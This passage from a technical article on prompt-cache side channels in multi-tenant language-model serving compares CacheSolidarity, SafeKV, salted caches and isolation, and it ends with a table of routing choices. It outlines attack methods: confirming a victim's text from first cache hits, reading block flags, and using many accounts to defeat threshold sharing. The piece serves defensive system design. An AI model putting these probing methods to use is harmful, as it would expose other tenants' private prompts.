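Pennas and colleagues argue that full isolation penalizes all users for attacks that few attempt. In their tests with 10 users and 1,000 requests, CacheSolidarity had up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower latency than isolating each user. It stayed within 5 to 10% of a fully shared cache on average and added only 0.007 ms of processing per request. The team built the workloads with varying amounts of reuse between users, so an operator whose tenants share little text should expect a smaller gain.

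The CacheSolidarity paper reports two gaps in the system's protection. The system cannot protect a secret in the first block, where there is no earlier block to flag, or text that the attacker guesses correctly before anyone else has reused it. In four public datasets, at most 1.35% of prompts had a secret in the first block. A language model guessed the secret on its first try in 3.24% of cases on average. Overall, CacheSolidarity protected about 96% of the prompts that contained secrets.

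That percentage applies to an attacker who has to guess the text. An attacker who already has the text and wants to confirm it needs only the first hit, which CacheSolidarity serves as usual. Sun and Xiao tested this case on the published code with the protection always on, after fixing a defect that left old flags on reused blocks. They detected the first hit with an advantage of about 0.98.

The victim's request determines where a later probe stops matching, so the flags became a second signal. Sun and Xiao read them with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. The two sets of results are compatible because CacheSolidarity makes reconstruction harder but does not prevent confirmation.

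CacheSolidarity's option to switch protection off under load, when the response times of hits and misses overlap too much to tell apart, also looks risky. The requests behind a probe can reveal a hit even when the probe's own response time doesn't, so protection could be off while hits are still detectable. Nobody has tested this attack against the switch, or tested CacheSolidarity behind a router. If each replica keeps its own flags, an attacker may get a first hit on every replica that holds the text.

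Other designs decide what to share based on its content. Pennas and colleagues rebuilt one of them, SafeKV, which uses rules and language models to keep sensitive text private. Their version protected 97% of the prompts containing secrets but missed indirect descriptions, such as a statement that a user works in the only bakery in the city.

Another approach shares a cached text between accounts only after a secret, random number of them have sent it. An attacker with enough accounts can send a guessed text until it becomes shared. If they also know when the victim will send that text, they can then detect the victim's cache hit.

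Pennas and colleagues recommend full isolation where security must be absolute. For a service whose tenants don't trust each other, the evidence favors salts, except for public templates whose use is no secret.

The table compares the routing choices. The speed entries use the invented example of 100 prompt tokens, the advantages come from Sun and Xiao's tests, and the other entries follow from the designs.

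| Choice | Prompt tokens computed | Exposure between tenants | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cache, cache-aware routing | 25 | High: advantage of 0.60 to 0.98 on two and four L40S replicas | One tenant, or tenants who may see each other's text |
| Shared cache, round robin | About 91 with one earlier copy | A single probe loses most of its advantage; one probe per replica recovers 0.34 to 0.84 | Short prompts with long answers, for simplicity and not as a defense |
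| Shared cache, random choice or earlier release | Between 25 and 91 | Partly lower; earlier release gives no protection in quiet hours | Controlling load |
| CacheSolidarity | Somewhat above 25 | First hit readable at 0.98; reconstruction harder | Text whose presence in the cache is not sensitive |
| Shared public template, salted after it | 25 if the template accounts for all reuse between tenants | Reveals recent use of the template | Long public instructions in front of private text |
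| Salted cache, routing by tenant or salted index | 40 | No hits between tenants; load remains visible | Default for tenants who don't trust each other |
| Salted shared pool, routing by load | About 40, mostly fetched from the pool | No hits between tenants if the store keeps the salt | Large fleets that already run a pool |
| Separate replicas for each tenant | 40, plus idle hardware | No shared cache or queue, unless replicas use a common store | A few large or regulated tenants |
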